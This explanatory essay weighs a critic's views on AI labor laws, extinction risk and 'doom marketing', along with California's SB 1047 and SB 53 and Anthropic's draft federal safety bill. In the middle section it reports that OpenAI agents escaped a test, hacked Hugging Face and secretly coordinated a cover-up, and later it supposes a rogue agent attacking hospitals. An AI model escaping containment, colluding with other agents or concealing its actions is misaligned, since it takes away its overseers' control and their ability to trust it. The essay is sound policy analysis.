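In September 2026, New York City's education department barred about 600,000 students in kindergarten through eighth grade from using AI for at least a year, and told teachers not to use AI to grade assignments. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), Merchant praised this as "simple, clear policy that minimizes ambiguities" and wondered why the city had not made the ban permanent.

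By that standard, AB 2148 is a good law, because it is easy to tell whether a teacher is human. SB 947 is worse, because it depends on how much weight a manager privately gave to a score. But simple bans work best where people broadly agree that a technology has no place, as with surveillance in bathrooms. A record of how much someone has produced can be fair evidence about her work, so it would be hard to justify banning employers from using software that compiles it.

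For cases like this, advance notice may fit Merchant's preferences best. It is almost as clear as a ban, since an employer either sent the notice or did not, and it leaves the employer free to use the software. SB 7 required notice for too many harmless tools, but a narrower version could apply only to systems that influence pay, hours, discipline or dismissal. Newsom has vetoed two bills that required advance notice, and he leaves office in January 2027, so the unions will have to persuade his successor.

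## How does he judge AI safety bills and policy written by AI companies?

Merchant prefers labor laws like California's, which restrict employers. Other bills restrict the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because supporters fear that such a model could cause a catastrophe. Merchant thinks people should worry more about the companies that own the models than about the models themselves. In October 2026 he attacked a safety bill that one of those companies had drafted.

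### Will AI kill everyone?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit his job at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had previously worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He posted on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. People who rarely talked about AI began asking Merchant how worried they should be.

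In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) says that AI will not go rogue and exterminate humanity. He thinks people should worry instead that AI systems have hacked companies and generated kill lists for the government, and that firms are selling AI with the stated purpose of replacing workers. The systems did these things, he argues, "because people have programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". He concludes that the danger comes from the people and corporations that profit from AI, and that the public can stop them. He likewise blames management for lost jobs.

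He conceded that the fear of extinction, though mistaken in his view, may strengthen the movement against the industry. AI executives had issued similar warnings in 2023 without causing this much alarm. Since then the companies had grown far richer, and the public had learned more about how their executives behave, how data centers harm their neighbors, and how often AI agents misbehave. Coxon's warning reached people who already distrusted the industry. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), David Futrelle of The Nation, a left-wing magazine, reported new demands for regulation in Washington.

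But the fear may not lead people to Merchant's remedies. Someone afraid of a rogue AI will probably ask for safety tests and a way to shut it down, and may not care whether a newspaper consults its reporters about a chatbot.

### Is the fear a sales pitch?

Merchant accuses the AI industry of "doom marketing", or advertising the power of its products by warning of catastrophe. He has done so since at least April 2023, when Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about a *Los Angeles Times* column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". Richard Seymour makes the same charge in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Investors who believe a technology could end the world will also believe it is worth an enormous amount of money.

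Coxon's resignation doesn't fit this theory well. He gave up his job to make the warning, and he accused his employer of recklessness, an accusation few companies would want in their advertising. He also anticipated the charge, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in the post that Merchant reproduced in *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears when speaking to the press because they want to sound sensible. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate what their staff believe.

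Others backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, left for METR, an AI safety organization.

Merchant does not accuse these people of lying. He writes that many in the industry were obsessed with existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe, even before the AI boom. A sincere belief can still be good for business, so the marketing charge may well explain why companies tolerate such talk, but it doesn't show whether the belief is true. A drug company profits when people fear a disease, and the disease may be just as dangerous as they think. The researchers' sacrifices are evidence only of their sincerity, and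 a figure like Hubinger's is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases.

The day after his post, in a podcast conversation with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, Merchant asked the better question of why the companies keep building their products if they believe there is even a small chance those products will kill everyone. Coxon made much the same complaint. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic usually answers that a leading AI company gets included in policy discussions in Washington, where it can argue for adequate safety policy.

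### Does AI do harm only when people direct it?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and planned a cover-up on message boards they had secretly built.

This incident doesn't weaken Merchant's claim that companies are responsible for what their systems do, since OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and failed to contain it. But the attack challenges his other claim, that AI does harm only because people direct it to. The agents were outside OpenAI's control, and they tried to hide what they had done from the people who were supposed to be directing them.

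Merchant uses the word "ultimately", so he could reply that people directed the agents in the sense that they designed them and switched them on. That would be equally true of a machine that killed everyone, so it gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible. Elsewhere in the post he writes that companies have "allowed" their systems to hack others, which is a better description because it blames the companies for negligence without implying that anyone ordered the hacking.

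Giving workers power over managers, as Merchant proposes, is not enough, because an AI agent that exceeds its orders could cause damage even at a company with an excellent union contract. The Politico journalists' right to advance notice, for example, would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test and not in a change to anyone's job. Preventing such attacks requires rules about how companies test and contain their models.

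Hacking a website falls far short of exterminating humanity, and Futrelle accepts that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an impression, formed after studying the evidence closely. The attack doesn't prove that Coxon is right, but it makes it hard to defend Merchant's flat assurance that AI *will not* exterminate the human race.

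### California's safety bills

Some writers on the left distrust the companies as much as Merchant does but still want laws to prevent AI catastrophes. Many of them supported California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. Lovely explains in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047* that the bill would have required the largest AI developers to adopt safeguards. A developer whose safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards could have been liable if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

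In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Garrison Lovely made the case for the bill and argued that the industry opposed it mainly to avoid liability. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, urged Newsom to sign it, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* counts unions and AI workers among its supporters.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Fortune, 2024). A year later he made nearly the same objection to the first No Robo Bosses Act, so safety campaigners and unions have a practical reason to work together.

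Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, returned in 2025 with a weaker bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The law protects whistleblowers, but it does not require any particular safeguard. Legislators also cut the maximum fine for a catastrophe from $10 million to $1 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

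One worry is that catastrophe bills take attention that labor bills need. California's record is mildly reassuring, because the state passed one such bill, SB 53, in 2025 and its largest package of AI labor laws a year later. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* combines the two concerns, arguing that AI threatens many kinds of catastrophic harm whether or not it causes extinction, and asking why "ruthless private companies" should have such power.

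### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft of a federal safety bill. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) adds that the harm would have to come from a cyberattack, a model evading its developer's controls, or the creation or release of a biological weapon.

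Under the draft, independent evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

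The department could not then block the model on its own authority. Hashim explains that it would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and it would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

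The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But California uses them to decide which dangers a company must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can step in. The definition seems reasonable for a reporting duty but is very demanding as a condition for stopping a model. The draft also requires the risk to be "imminent", where SB 53 requires only that it be "material". Its list of causes is shorter too, leaving out, for example, the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that SB 53 includes.

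### Two tests of the trigger

Suppose a national retailer uses an AI model to decide whom to fire. The model misreads the staff records, and the retailer wrongly dismisses 30,000 people, who each lose $40,000 in pay before finding other work. The $1.2 billion in damage is over the limit. But the case involves no weapon or cyberattack, and the model does not evade anyone's control, so the government could not use the bill to block it.

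This omission is defensible. Blocking a model that millions of people use would be a strange response to one retailer's mistake. A labor law requiring a human check before each dismissal would deal with it better.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into a hospital chain's computers. The attack costs $300 million, and delays in treatment seriously injure 20 patients. The cause is on the list, but the harm is well below both limits. SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. If the draft does the same, four such attacks would not meet the $1 billion limit, even though they would cost $1.2 billion in total.

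The government would have one way around this. Because the trigger concerns harm a model might do next, not harm it has already done, officials could argue that an agent capable of attacking one hospital chain could soon attack ten. They would have to convince a judge that this danger was imminent, which would be difficult if nobody knew where or when the agent would attack.

The hospital case is the more serious gap, since stopping rogue agents is one of the bill's main purposes.

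### Is the bill a "bad joke"?

Merchant called the draft "a bad joke, and a remarkably self-serving one" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026). In his view, it would legally permit models to risk killing dozens of people and presumably shield Anthropic from liability. He noted that it would not have let the government intervene in any of the summer's incidents, though some were felonies. He also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argued that a weak law would make the company look responsible and reduce the political will for a stronger one.

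Some of Merchant's criticism goes too far. Limiting when the government can block a model does not permit companies to cause harm below that limit. A company could still be prosecuted or sued over a smaller attack unless the bill said otherwise, and Merchant only presumes that it would. He also says the bill would force Anthropic to change "precisely nothing", but it would make outside evaluations a legal duty. Hashim praises its provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

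His charge of regulatory capture is stronger, and the best evidence for it comes from people who take the risk of extinction seriously. Calvin said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Hashim prefers the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, partly because it sets standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that these evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

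If Anthropic builds frontier models partly to gain influence over safety policy, this draft is a poor result. The reaction to it also complicates Merchant's account of doom marketing, because many people who fear extinction were trying to stop an AI company from getting the law it wanted.

Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had promoted since June. The court's role also has a better justification than Merchant allows. Hashim writes that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted Anthropic, and a government that could block models at will might use that power to punish companies it disliked. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable precaution against this, but the risk does not justify telling the judge to consider only the downsides of blocking a model.

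Merchant also objects to the other AI companies' plans for serving the public, which he dismisses as "soft, self-serving AI social policies of their own design". He thinks the companies offer them to repair their image, at a time when polls find that most Americans consider AI bad for society. His objection needs some refinement as a general rule, because companies also help write the union contracts he admires. The studios negotiated every line of the writers' AI terms, but the writers had been on strike for months and could refuse a bad offer. Nobody with comparable power negotiated with Anthropic when it wrote its draft.

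### Lobbying and federal preemption

Merchant gave Anthropic's bill almost no chance of passing as written. He took it mainly as a sign of how much "clout and cash" the AI companies are spending in Congress. He had long made similar complaints about California. In *Silicon Valley's capture of our political institutions is all but complete*, he suggested that the state's 2025 legislative session might have left people worse off than if the state had passed no AI laws.

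He especially dislikes the draft's use of federal preemption, which blocks states from making their own rules. The industry's allies in Washington had already tried this several times. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a measure to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI, according to Common Dreams. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that December. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) identified California as having the most to lose, since it had enacted more AI rules than any other state. Labor unions were among more than 140 organizations that asked Congress to stop the policy.

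Merchant calls the preemption effort "dubiously legal", which is a fair description of the order. In a commentary, LawAI considers it unlikely that federal courts would override the states' policy judgments, although it expects that a law favoring a state's own companies could be struck down. The description does not fit Anthropic's bill, because Congress can override state law by statute. Merchant therefore has more reason to worry about a bill that passes than about the order.

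In June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Its own draft would replace state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If the hospital attack happened in California, the state could not suspend the model on those grounds, even if the federal government failed to act.

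The labor laws are probably safer, because the draft targets laws that govern frontier AI, while the No Robo Bosses Act governs what employers do with any kind of software. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough". Unions have good reason to read the new version closely, because more and more workplace software runs on frontier models, and a loosely worded bill could give employers grounds to argue that it overrides the labor laws too.
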